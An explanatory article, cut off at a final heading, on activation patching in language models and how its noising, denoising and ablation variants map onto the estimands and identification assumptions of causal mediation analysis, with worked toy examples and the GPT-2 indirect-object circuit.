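# Activation patching and the identification assumptions of causal mediation analysis

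## Activation patching and causal mediation analysis

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores the numbers that an internal part computes. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replacing that part's output with the stored numbers. If the network's output changes, the part affects the behaviour, and the size of the change measures how much. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by analysing their internal computation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard tool for this purpose and list its other names: causal tracing, interchange intervention, representation denoising and causal mediation analysis.

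Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics, older than activation patching and used mainly in epidemiology. It divides the effect of a cause into the share that passes through some intermediate variable and the share that does not. Activation patching borrows the quantity it calculates from this field, along with the practice of calling that quantity a causal effect. Epidemiologists also specify the assumptions behind the quantity, and a study that violates them may get a wrong answer. According to Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, interpretability researchers have seldom examined these assumptions.

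### Inside a transformer

A language model takes text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The models in this literature are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text. Every component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in, where later components can read it.

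Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. A weight is large when a vector computed at the current position (the query) matches a vector computed at the position being weighted (the key). Researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position.

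If x is the stream that enters a layer with twelve heads, the stream after the heads is

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and the stream that leaves the layer is z + MLP(z). GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI published in 2019, has twelve such layers and therefore 144 heads. The label L9H6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

When L9H6 adds its output to the stream, the stream still carries what earlier layers put there, along with the output of the eleven other heads in layer 9. A component's bypass is all the routes from input to output that go around it, and every component in a transformer has one.

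After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for each token, called a logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total to give probabilities. Patching studies usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one. The softmax total cancels when one probability is divided by the other, so the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of their ratio. A difference of 3.56 therefore means the right answer is about 35 times as probable as the competing one. A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

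### One experiment, three runs

Zhang and Nanda illustrate the procedure with two short prompts. The clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", calls for "Rome". The experimenter picks a component, say one attention head, and runs the model three times:

1. on the clean prompt, storing the head's output;
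2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome";
3. on the corrupted prompt again, with the stored output in place of the head's own. Everything downstream of the head runs as usual on whatever it now receives.

The patching effect is the logit difference in the patched run minus that in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. In a hypothetical example where the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and −2 after the patch, the effect is 2 out of a possible 8, or 0.25. The experimenter repeats this for every head and plots the results as a map of the network.

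Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, puts in the head's corrupted activation and measures how much performance drops. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, the noising effect is 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as a search for activations that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a search for activations that are necessary to maintain it. The two effects can differ, as 2 and 3 do here, because a head's influence on the output can depend on activations elsewhere in the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models (networks that score how good a response is), has built-in modes for both, with noising as the default.

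### Exposure, mediator and outcome

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease, or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect on it. The drug is the exposure, aspirin intake is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. Part of the drug's effect on recovery may therefore occur through the aspirin.

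To separate the parts, we write a for taking the drug and a' for not taking it. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take on the drug, and M(a') is the amount she would take without it. Y(a, M(a')) is her outcome if she takes the drug but only as much aspirin as she would have taken without it. Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), the outcome when she takes the drug and nobody interferes with the aspirin.

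In activation patching, the clean prompt is a, the corrupted prompt is a', the component's activation is M and the logit difference is Y.

| Effect | Definition | For the patient | For the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | Drug against no drug | Clean run against corrupted run |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | On the drug, change aspirin from its untreated to its treated level | Noising |
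| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | Off the drug, make the same change in aspirin | Denoising |
| Natural direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | Add the drug, keep aspirin at its untreated level | Change the prompt, keep the component at its corrupted activation |
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | Add the drug, give everyone the same dose m | Change the prompt, keep the component at one chosen value m |

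The NIE and the natural direct effect add up to the total effect, because the term Y(a, M(a')) cancels.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If recovery is scored as 1 and no recovery as 0, and aspirin alone does nothing for her, the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero disables the drug. The NIE is 1 and the PIE is 0. The controlled direct effect is 1 if aspirin is fixed at an adequate dose and 0 if it is fixed at zero. The share of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin therefore depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used, since it is all of the effect under the NIE and none under the PIE.

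The names are confusing. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the exposure at a', so it is the PIE in the table. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls that quantity "pure" and reserves "natural" for the version with the exposure at a. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's usage for networks because noising is the more common procedure. From here on, NIE and PIE have VanderWeele's meanings.

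Each row of the table is an estimand, the quantity a study aims to learn. An estimand is identified under given conditions if the available evidence then fixes a single value for it. A randomised trial identifies the average total effect, since chance alone decides who gets the drug, but it does not by itself identify the natural effects. Finding Y(a, M(a')) for a patient means giving her the drug together with the dose of aspirin she would have taken without the drug, and nobody can observe that dose in a patient who is already on the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that an experimenter would have to test the same group of people twice, once treated and once untreated. Such repeat tests are rarely feasible, so epidemiologists rely on assumptions to identify the natural effects.

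### From epidemiology to language models

Robins and Greenland's paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, already covered nonlinear models, but indirect effects remained awkward to handle until Pearl's paper nine years later. An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables fixed, but can't isolate an indirect effect this way because the direct route stays open. In a linear model this hardly matters, since the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, and the direct effect is the same at whatever level the mediator is held. In a nonlinear model the level matters, so the subtraction no longer clearly gives the indirect effect. Pearl instead left the exposure unchanged and gave the mediator the value it would have had under the other exposure. Activation patching does the same thing, with the prompt as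 the exposure and a model component as the mediator.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the framework to gender bias in language models. A neuron takes the place of the aspirin in the earlier example, since the input influences the neuron and the neuron affects the output. In their worked example, the model is given "The nurse said that" and assigns a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1, and that change is the total effect. To find the indirect effect, they kept the "nurse" prompt, set one neuron to the value it takes under "man" and measured how much the ratio changed. They did a similar analysis of attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads was enough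 to match the effect of changing all 144.

They also saw an advantage in studying models instead of patients. Robins and Greenland had described the obstacle that nobody can test the same patient both treated and untreated. This obstacle does not arise with a model, because an experimenter can run it on the same sentence under any intervention.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use causal mediation analysis to organize a survey of interpretability research by the type of mediator each study uses. A mediator may be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer's activation vector, or a direction in activation space that doesn't correspond to any single neuron. They define a component's indirect effect as the difference in a chosen measure between an ordinary run and a run in which the experimenter sets the component to another value. The experimenter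 can take that value from another prompt, average it over many prompts, set it to zero, or add noise. They warn that this choice significantly affects which components turn out to be influential.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Much of the debate about what patches mean concerns one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, the correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

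A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads together carry out this procedure as a circuit. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The replacement activations came from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the grammar, but no name repeats and no single answer is right. Zhang and Nanda instead change the second "John" to "Mary", which leaves a valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer.

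The 26 heads fall into seven groups, listed here roughly in the order in which information passes through them.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction Heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Detect the repetition by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
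| S-Inhibition Heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the last token, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend as the Name Movers do, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute to the answer once the Name Movers are out of action |

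Wang and colleagues support these labels with more than patching. The Name Mover Heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. In a separate test of copying, the name that such a head attended to was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-Inhibition Heads, patching suggests that the position of the name matters more than its identity. When the four heads received activations from sentences with the positions of the two names swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When the activations also carried the wrong name as the repeated one, it fell to −3.16.

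The team found the backup heads unexpectedly. To check that they had missed no copies of the Name Movers, they knocked out all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour and compensated. The team kept eight of these heads, using a cut-off they admit was arbitrary. Four behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favour the subject.

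When the study knocked out every attention head outside the circuit's 26 and left the MLP layers intact, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference. This share is called the circuit's faithfulness. The circuit is therefore an incomplete account of the behaviour, and it explains little about the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed. It is still the closest thing the field has to a known right answer in a real language model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in a network, and they attribute its standing to people having worked it out by hand, testing groups of heads as well as single ones.

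Patching one head at a time does not recover it. Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small on this task and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference as their measure, they detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads, which write the answer. The other two also had patching effects, but these were too small to meet the threshold. Patching produces a number for any component, whatever the rest of the network is doing, so interpreting that number as the component's contribution requires further assumptions.

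## Which mediation assumptions a forward pass satisfies by construction

Y(a, M(a')) is a patient's outcome on the drug if she takes the amount of aspirin she would have taken off it. No patient's record contains this outcome, so epidemiologists estimate its average from the records of different patients, and each of their assumptions justifies a step in that estimate. A network can produce the outcome directly in one forward pass (one run from input to output), so patching doesn't need most of these assumptions. Some are needed again when a model generates text at random or when researchers can only observe its components.

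### The assumptions and the formula they support

Xian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Family Decision-Making and Perceived Social Support in the Mental Health*, studied mothers of infants in rural China. The exposure was how much say a mother had in family decisions, the mediator was how supported she felt, and one outcome was her depression score six months later. They estimated that about 22% of the exposure's effect on depression ran through support. To read that figure causally they needed several conditions, which they take from VanderWeele:

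- Consistency: a mother who happens to have a certain level of support has the same outcome as she would if someone had assigned her that level.
- Positivity: every level of support found among mothers with little say also occurs among mothers with a lot of say.
- No interference: one mother's situation does not affect another mother's outcome.
- No unmeasured confounding: the researchers have measured every common cause of exposure and outcome, of exposure and mediator, and of mediator and outcome. Family wealth might affect both support and depression, for example, so the team adjusted for household assets.
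- No intermediate confounding: no common cause of mediator and outcome is itself an effect of the exposure. If having more say led a mother to take a job, and the job changed both her support and her mood, the job would violate this condition.

The ban on intermediate confounding usually stands in for a more abstract condition, cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, write it as

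Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a') for every m,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In the drug example, the aspirin a patient would take off the drug must carry no information about how she would fare on the drug at a fixed dose m. The name refers to the two worlds involved, since she cannot be both on and off the drug.

With these conditions, the average of the missing outcome follows in three steps:

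E[Y(a, M(a'))]

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] · P(M(a') = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a') = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a')

The last line is the mediational g-formula, which contains only quantities that a study can record. The first step groups patients by the aspirin dose they would take without the drug, and it makes no causal assumptions. The second step drops the condition M(a') = m, which cross-world independence permits. The third step replaces hypothetical quantities with observed ones. The average of Y(a, m) becomes the average outcome among patients who took the drug and dose m, if nothing confounds the outcome with the drug or with the aspirin. The distribution of M(a') becomes the distribution of doses among untreated patients, if nothing confounds the drug with the aspirin. Consistency equates a recorded outcome with the hypothetical one, and positivity guarantees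 treated patients at every dose in the sum. Without interference, a patient's outcome depends only on her own drug and dose, so the notation Y(a, m) makes sense.

Suppose that 40% of untreated patients take aspirin, and that 80% of patients on the drug recover with aspirin and 30% without it. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. If 70% of patients on the drug recover overall, the average NIE is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

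This answer depends heavily on cross-world independence. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, derived bounds under the other assumptions alone. With the same numbers, the average of Y(a, M(a')) could lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. It reaches 0.70 if everyone who would take aspirin when off the drug (40% of patients) would recover on the drug with aspirin, and half of the rest (another 30%) would recover on the drug without aspirin. The NIE could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.50. Data from more patients would not narrow this range, because it doesn't come from sampling error.

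### Knee surgery and the two worlds

Andrews and Didelez argue that a lack of intermediate confounding implies cross-world independence only in a model of the kind Pearl uses, where each variable depends on its listed causes and its own noise, and the noise terms are all independent of one another. Researchers often take cross-world independence for granted when they find no intermediate confounding, but Andrews and Didelez constructed a medical example where it fails without such confounding.

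The exposure is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed (slow or normal) and the outcome is quality of life. Some people carry a hypothetical genetic marker that starts to act at around age 50. Without surgery, it damages the knee and slows walking. Surgery stops this because the marker cannot harm an artificial joint, but carriers heal badly and their scars reduce their quality of life. The scars do not affect walking speed.

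The marker affects quality of life but not walking speed among people who have had surgery, and affects quality of life only through walking speed among people who haven't. It is not a common cause of mediator and outcome in either group, so the ordinary no-confounding conditions all hold. But it affects both M(a'), walking speed without surgery, and Y(a, m), quality of life with surgery. The g-formula takes the average quality of life of slow walkers who had surgery and applies it to people who would walk slowly without surgery. The second population contains more carriers of the marker, and so more people who would scar.

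The formula's error depends on whether scarring does more harm at some walking speeds than at others. In the linear version of the example, the error is the covariance between the marker and unoperated walking speed, multiplied by a coefficient for how much the marker's harm after surgery varies with walking speed. If the scars are equally harmful at every speed, the coefficient is zero and the formula gives the right average. Andrews and Didelez calculated the error for 327,680 combinations of settings. It reached 3.3 points when quality of life was on a continuous scale with a baseline between 40 and 60. With a yes-or-no outcome it reached 0.04. In that case the true direct effect and the formula's value were −0.055 and −0.017, not necessarily in that order, which they calculated as a relative difference of almost 70%. The bounds for the same case ran from −0.424 to 0.566.

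An ordinary trial cannot detect the problem. Randomising surgery shows how fast some people walk without it and how well others live with it. Even if researchers could also assign walking speeds, they would learn the average of Y(a, m) for each speed from people whose unoperated walking speed they never saw. Each person reveals only one of the two quantities, and the assumption is about how the two are related. Robins and Richardson describe a case in which the formula is false although every prediction about experiments on the exposure, mediator and outcome is correct, so none of those experiments could reveal the error.

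*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) recounts the long-standing complaint that cross-world assumptions are opaque as well as unverifiable. One response has been to replace natural effects with separable effects, which split the exposure into parts. Robins and Richardson adapt Pearl's example of smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks to illustrate this. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Then a smoker with a non-smoker's blood pressure is someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes, and a trial of such cigarettes could check the estimate. This approach requires a substantive claim about how the exposure divides, which many exposures will not satisfy.

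### A crossover trial without carryover

In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments, one after the other. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that a crossover trial of the exposure alone is not enough to identify the NIE. Such a trial yields M(a') and Y(a) for the same person, but identifying the NIE also requires that person's outcome under exposure a with the mediator held at M(a').

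The experimenter must therefore intervene on the mediator in the second period. Robins and Richardson describe the procedure that Robins and Greenland had in mind, in which the experimenter withholds the exposure, records the mediator, returns the participant to her state before the experiment, then applies the exposure while setting the mediator to the recorded value. Robins and Richardson note that returning her to that state is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death. Andrews and Didelez speak of a crossover trial "without carryover effects". Real crossover trials only approximate this, and Josephy, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2015), in *Within-Subject Mediation Analysis in AB/BA Crossover Designs*, needed further assumptions to identify direct and indirect effects from them.

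For a trained network the procedure is routine, because noising already follows it. The run on the corrupted prompt supplies M(a'), and a fresh run on the clean prompt, with that activation patched in, gives Y(a, M(a')). The fresh run returns the network to its earlier state with no carryover, because running the network does not change its weights and a fresh run keeps nothing from the previous one. The same input and the same patch also always give the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines.

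The component computes M = f(x) from the prompt x, and the rest of the network computes Y = g(x, m) from the prompt and the component's activation. The experimenter can run both functions, and so can compute Y(a, M(a')) directly as g(a, f(a')), whereas the g-formula is an attempt to infer it from runs in which nobody intervened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual realizable if physical operations can produce samples from its distribution, including the dependence between different counterfactuals for the same unit. Y(a, M(a')) is always realizable for a network whose weights the experimenter holds, but rarely for a patient.

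The point also settles a worry about the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that every component in a transformer has a "recanting witness", a variable that lies both on the path through the mediator and on a route around it. This is the intermediate confounder under another name. Suppose L is the output of an earlier head that feeds both the patched component and later layers directly. The outcome of interest is then

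Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a'))),

which requires L to take its clean value on one route and its corrupted value on the other. No patient can have both values at once, which is why standard interventional experiments cannot recover the effect. A patched run does have both. The stored activation already reflects L(a'), and the clean run supplies L(a) to everything else. The recanting witness therefore does not prevent anyone from computing the NIE or the PIE, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute both exactly. It does mean that the patched component and its bypass can interact, so the NIE can be known exactly and still be hard to interpret.

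### The list applied to one patch

The table covers the simplest case, with one prompt pair, one whole component and one metric calculated from the logits. An assumption is irrelevant if the effect can be computed without it, and open if the computation doesn't show whether it holds.

| Assumption | In a patched run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Patching in a component's own activation leaves the output unchanged, which the experimenter can check. An activation from another prompt may still not correspond to any state the model would reach by itself. | Met for the calculation, open for the interpretation |
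| Positivity | The clean prompt never produces the corrupted activation. The experimenter writes it in and needs no natural examples, though the model may treat the combination abnormally. | Irrelevant to the calculation, open for the interpretation |
| No interference | Separate runs do not affect one another. | Met |
| No confounding of exposure with mediator or outcome | The experimenter chooses both prompts, and nothing else differs between the runs. The prompts may differ in more than the feature under study. | Met for the prompts, open for the feature |
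| No confounding of mediator with outcome | The patch overrides whatever normally determines the activation. | Irrelevant |
| No intermediate confounding | Earlier layers violate it, but the patched run uses both of their values. | Irrelevant |
| Cross-world independence | M(a') and Y(a, m) are fixed numbers or vectors, and constants are always independent. | Met trivially |

Positivity shows most clearly how far patching is from an observational study. To use the g-formula on this prompt pair, a researcher would need unpatched runs in which the clean prompt occurred with the corrupted activation. If the two activations differ, there are no such runs, because the clean prompt always produces M(a), and the formula would require an average over an empty set. An experimenter who can write to the network can instead set the activation directly and measure the output.

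Patching studies usually report an average over many prompt pairs, and cross-world independence can fail across those pairs. For example, prompts with unusual names might produce unusual activations in the corrupted run and an unusual response when those activations are patched into the clean run. The average is still correct because the experimenter computes Y(a, M(a')) for each pair before averaging.

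The result can change when a study mixes activations from different pairs. Suppose there are two pairs and a component whose activation is either 0 or 1. In the first pair, the corrupted prompt produces activation 0, and the clean run's logit difference is 4 when the activation is set to 0 but falls to 0 when it is set to 1. In the second pair, the corrupted prompt produces activation 1, and the clean run's logit difference is 0 when the activation is set to 0 but rises to 4 when it is set to 1. Patching each clean run from its own partner gives 4 both times. Patching from a randomly chosen pair gives an average of 2, and so does the g-formula, because it ignores which activation belongs with which prompt. Both averages are legitimate quantities, but only the matched-pair average is the average of Y(a, M(a')).

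### When the output is sampled text

A language model's logits are deterministic, but the next token is usually drawn at random from the probabilities computed from them. If the outcome is the token and not its logit, two runs on the same prompt can differ without any intervention. For example, suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and the patch has no effect. If the tokens are drawn independently, the unpatched run will still produce "Paris" and the patched run something else 24% of the time.

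Many questions don't depend on the randomness of sampling. For example, a researcher can measure how much a patch lowers the probability of "Paris" by computing that probability from the logits in each run. The cross-world problem arises with questions about a particular piece of text, such as whether the model would still have written "Paris" on this occasion if a certain head had been patched. Answering such a question requires assuming that both runs use the same random draws to sample tokens.

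The Gumbel-max trick is one way to share sampling noise between runs. For each token i in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, converts it to gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and adds this to the token's logit ℓᵢ. It then picks the token with the largest total ℓᵢ + gᵢ, which gives each token exactly its softmax probability. Because the noise is separate from the logits, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) can record the noise behind a piece of student writing, change the prompt to ask for a different target score, and replay the same noise on the new logits. Any difference in the new text is then due to the prompt rather than to new random draws.

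*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) introduced an algorithm for generating counterfactuals of existing texts whose sampling noise was not recorded. The algorithm samples noise values consistent with the observed text and uses them to generate the counterfactual. In the paper's experiments, common ways of editing a model's internals had considerable unwanted side effects on the text. These effects are easier to see when the two texts share the same noise, because separately sampled noise would make them differ even without an edit.

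Shared noise removes the ambiguity only once someone has specified how the sampler turns noise into a token. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.3 and "London" 0.2. A patch lowers the logit of "Paris" alone, and the probabilities become 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28. One common alternative to the Gumbel-max sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in order, according to their probabilities, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number u. If u is 0.75, it picks "Rome" before the patch, since "Rome" occupies 0.5 to 0.8, and "London" after it, since "Rome" now occupies 0.30 to 0.72. The Gumbel-max sampler can never make that switch, because the patch lowers only the total for "Paris", so if "Rome" had the largest total before, it still does. Both samplers match the model's probabilities in each run, so sampled text can't show which counterfactual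 is right, however much of it there is. If the experimenter wrote the sampler and saved its random numbers, the code determines the counterfactual. Otherwise the counterfactual depends on an assumption about how outcomes in the two worlds are related, just as it does for the surgical patients.

The problem also returns in full when researchers can observe a model's internals but not change them, as when they have a log of activations and outputs but not the weights needed for a new run. The network is still deterministic, but they cannot run it to compute Y(a, M(a')). They must estimate this quantity from the logged runs, which requires the g-formula and its assumptions, including positivity. Often no logged run will combine the input and the activation they need.

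### Counterfactuals that a rerun can check

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are less optimistic about counterfactuals in networks. They sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes the refusal rate across a set of prompts. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues put activation patching on the middle rung and write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

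Joshi and colleagues again use the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, asking what the model would have output about the Eiffel Tower if its layer 5 activations had been those for the Colosseum. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the unobserved background factors behind what actually happened, action makes the change, and prediction works out the consequences with the background factors held fixed. They argue that standard patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model (the equations linking the variables) that the other two steps require.

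For logits, this seems to be mistaken. The paper's notation defines each layer's activations as a fixed function of the previous layer's, and those functions are the structural model. The equations contain no noise, so an experimenter who has the prompt and the weights has nothing left to infer in the abduction step. The prediction step is the rest of the forward pass. The paper defines a counterfactual output as the one an intervention would have produced with all other external factors held fixed, and a patched run returns exactly that output. In the Eiffel Tower case, if the two prompts are equally long and the patch replaces everything that layer 5 passes on, the later layers receive exactly what they received from the Colosseum prompt, so the model gives the same answer it gave there.

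The same reasoning applies to Joshi and colleagues' remarks on necessity. They argue that patching shows that a set of components is sufficient to change the output, whereas necessity is the counterfactual claim that, for a given input, setting the components to zero would have changed the output. An experimenter can test that claim by setting them to zero. Whether zero is the right value to substitute remains uncertain, but that question concerns the choice of intervention. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both noising and denoising in practice. They also leave open when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, and suggest that it may not when components are coupled through the residual stream. When the outcome is the logits and a stored activation is patched into a named component, the two always coincide, because the patched run recomputes everything downstream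 in the stream.

Much of their warning concerns other claims, and it is justified for those. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is a counterfactual about recognition, but the network's code doesn't explicitly compute a variable called recognition. Researchers have to show which activations correspond to recognising harm before a patch can test the sentence. "This is the circuit for refusal" also implies that no other set of components would do, which one patched run cannot establish. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The patterns they list include patching results in papers that use words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". These words do go beyond the evidence, because they add a meaning or a claim of uniqueness that rerunning the same prompt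 would not establish.

Safety researchers also ask whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. If the prompt, the weights and the sampler's random numbers were saved, a developer can find out by rerunning the model without the intervention. Without the random numbers, the developer can only estimate how likely a harmful output would have been. If the model was acting as an agent and had already sent messages or altered files, a faithful rerun would also require restoring everything it touched to its earlier state. That may be possible in a test environment, but not if people have read the messages, because they will remember them.

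## What each kind of patch estimates

A researcher can rerun a network with any combination of prompt and activation, so two correct studies of the same component can report different numbers. The numbers differ because the studies subtract different runs. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how:

Y = 2M + B + 3MB

Here M is the component's activation, B is whatever the bypass carries, and Y is the logit difference. Both M and B equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The term 3MB is a contribution that appears only when both are present, as it might if a later head needed information from each. There are four possible runs:

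| | Clean prompt (B = 1) | Corrupted prompt (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation (M = 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Corrupted activation (M = 0) | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is 6 − 0 = 6. Noising starts from the clean run and swaps in the corrupted activation, which lowers Y from 6 to 1, so the NIE is 5. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and swaps in the clean activation, which raises Y from 0 to 2, so the PIE is 2. Patching studies often divide these effects by the total effect, which here attributes 83% of the behaviour to the component under noising and 33% under denoising. The whole gap comes from the 3MB term, because noising removes it while denoising leaves it at zero.

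Researchers also use "activation patching" for several other operations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, find the terminology inconsistent and propose "interchange intervention" for the case where the new value comes from a run on another input. The table lists the common operations and their results in the toy model. Here, m* is a fixed value that the experimenter chooses, and G is the component's activation on a prompt drawn at random from a pool.

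| Operation | Contrast | Toy model | Estimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 5 | NIE |
| Denoising | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 2 | PIE |
| Zero ablation | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | 5 | Effect of setting the component to zero on the clean prompt |
| Mean ablation | Y(a) − Y(a, m*), with m* an average activation | 2.5 at m* = 0.5 | Effect of setting the component to m* on the clean prompt |
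| Same value under both prompts | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | 2.5 at m* = 0.5 | Controlled direct effect |
| Resample ablation | Y(a) − average of Y(a, G) | 2.5 if half the pool is clean and half corrupted | Close to a randomised interventional effect |

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation gives the same effect as noising in the toy model only because the corrupted activation is 0. Fixing the component at m* on the clean prompt lowers Y by 5 − 5m*. The effect of mean ablation therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. It is 5 for corrupted prompts, whose mean activation is 0, 2.5 for an equal mixture of clean and corrupted prompts, and 0 for clean prompts.

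Neither operation estimates an indirect effect, because neither measures how changing the prompt changes the component. If M equals 1 on both prompts, the component transmits nothing about the difference between them. The NIE and PIE are then both 0, but zero ablation still lowers Y by 5.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that handle the difference between the two people. It misses any component that signals that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. Ablation could find such a component, though it would not reveal what the component does. Geiger and colleagues similarly note that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept, without characterising how.

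Mean ablation inserts an average of several activations, which is usually not an activation that any prompt produces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the mean ablations in the original IOI study define neither a PIE nor an interaction term. In the toy model, replacing 2M with 2M² leaves all four runs in the first table unchanged, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but the mean-ablation effect at 0.5 rises from 2.5 to 3. Resampling from an equal pool still gives 2.5, because it inserts only 0 or 1.

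Mean and resample ablation can agree closely in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year. They measured how ablating one early MLP layer changed the effect of ablating another. For all six pairs of layers, the two methods gave results of the same sign, within 0.05 of each other in logit difference.

### Holding the component at one value

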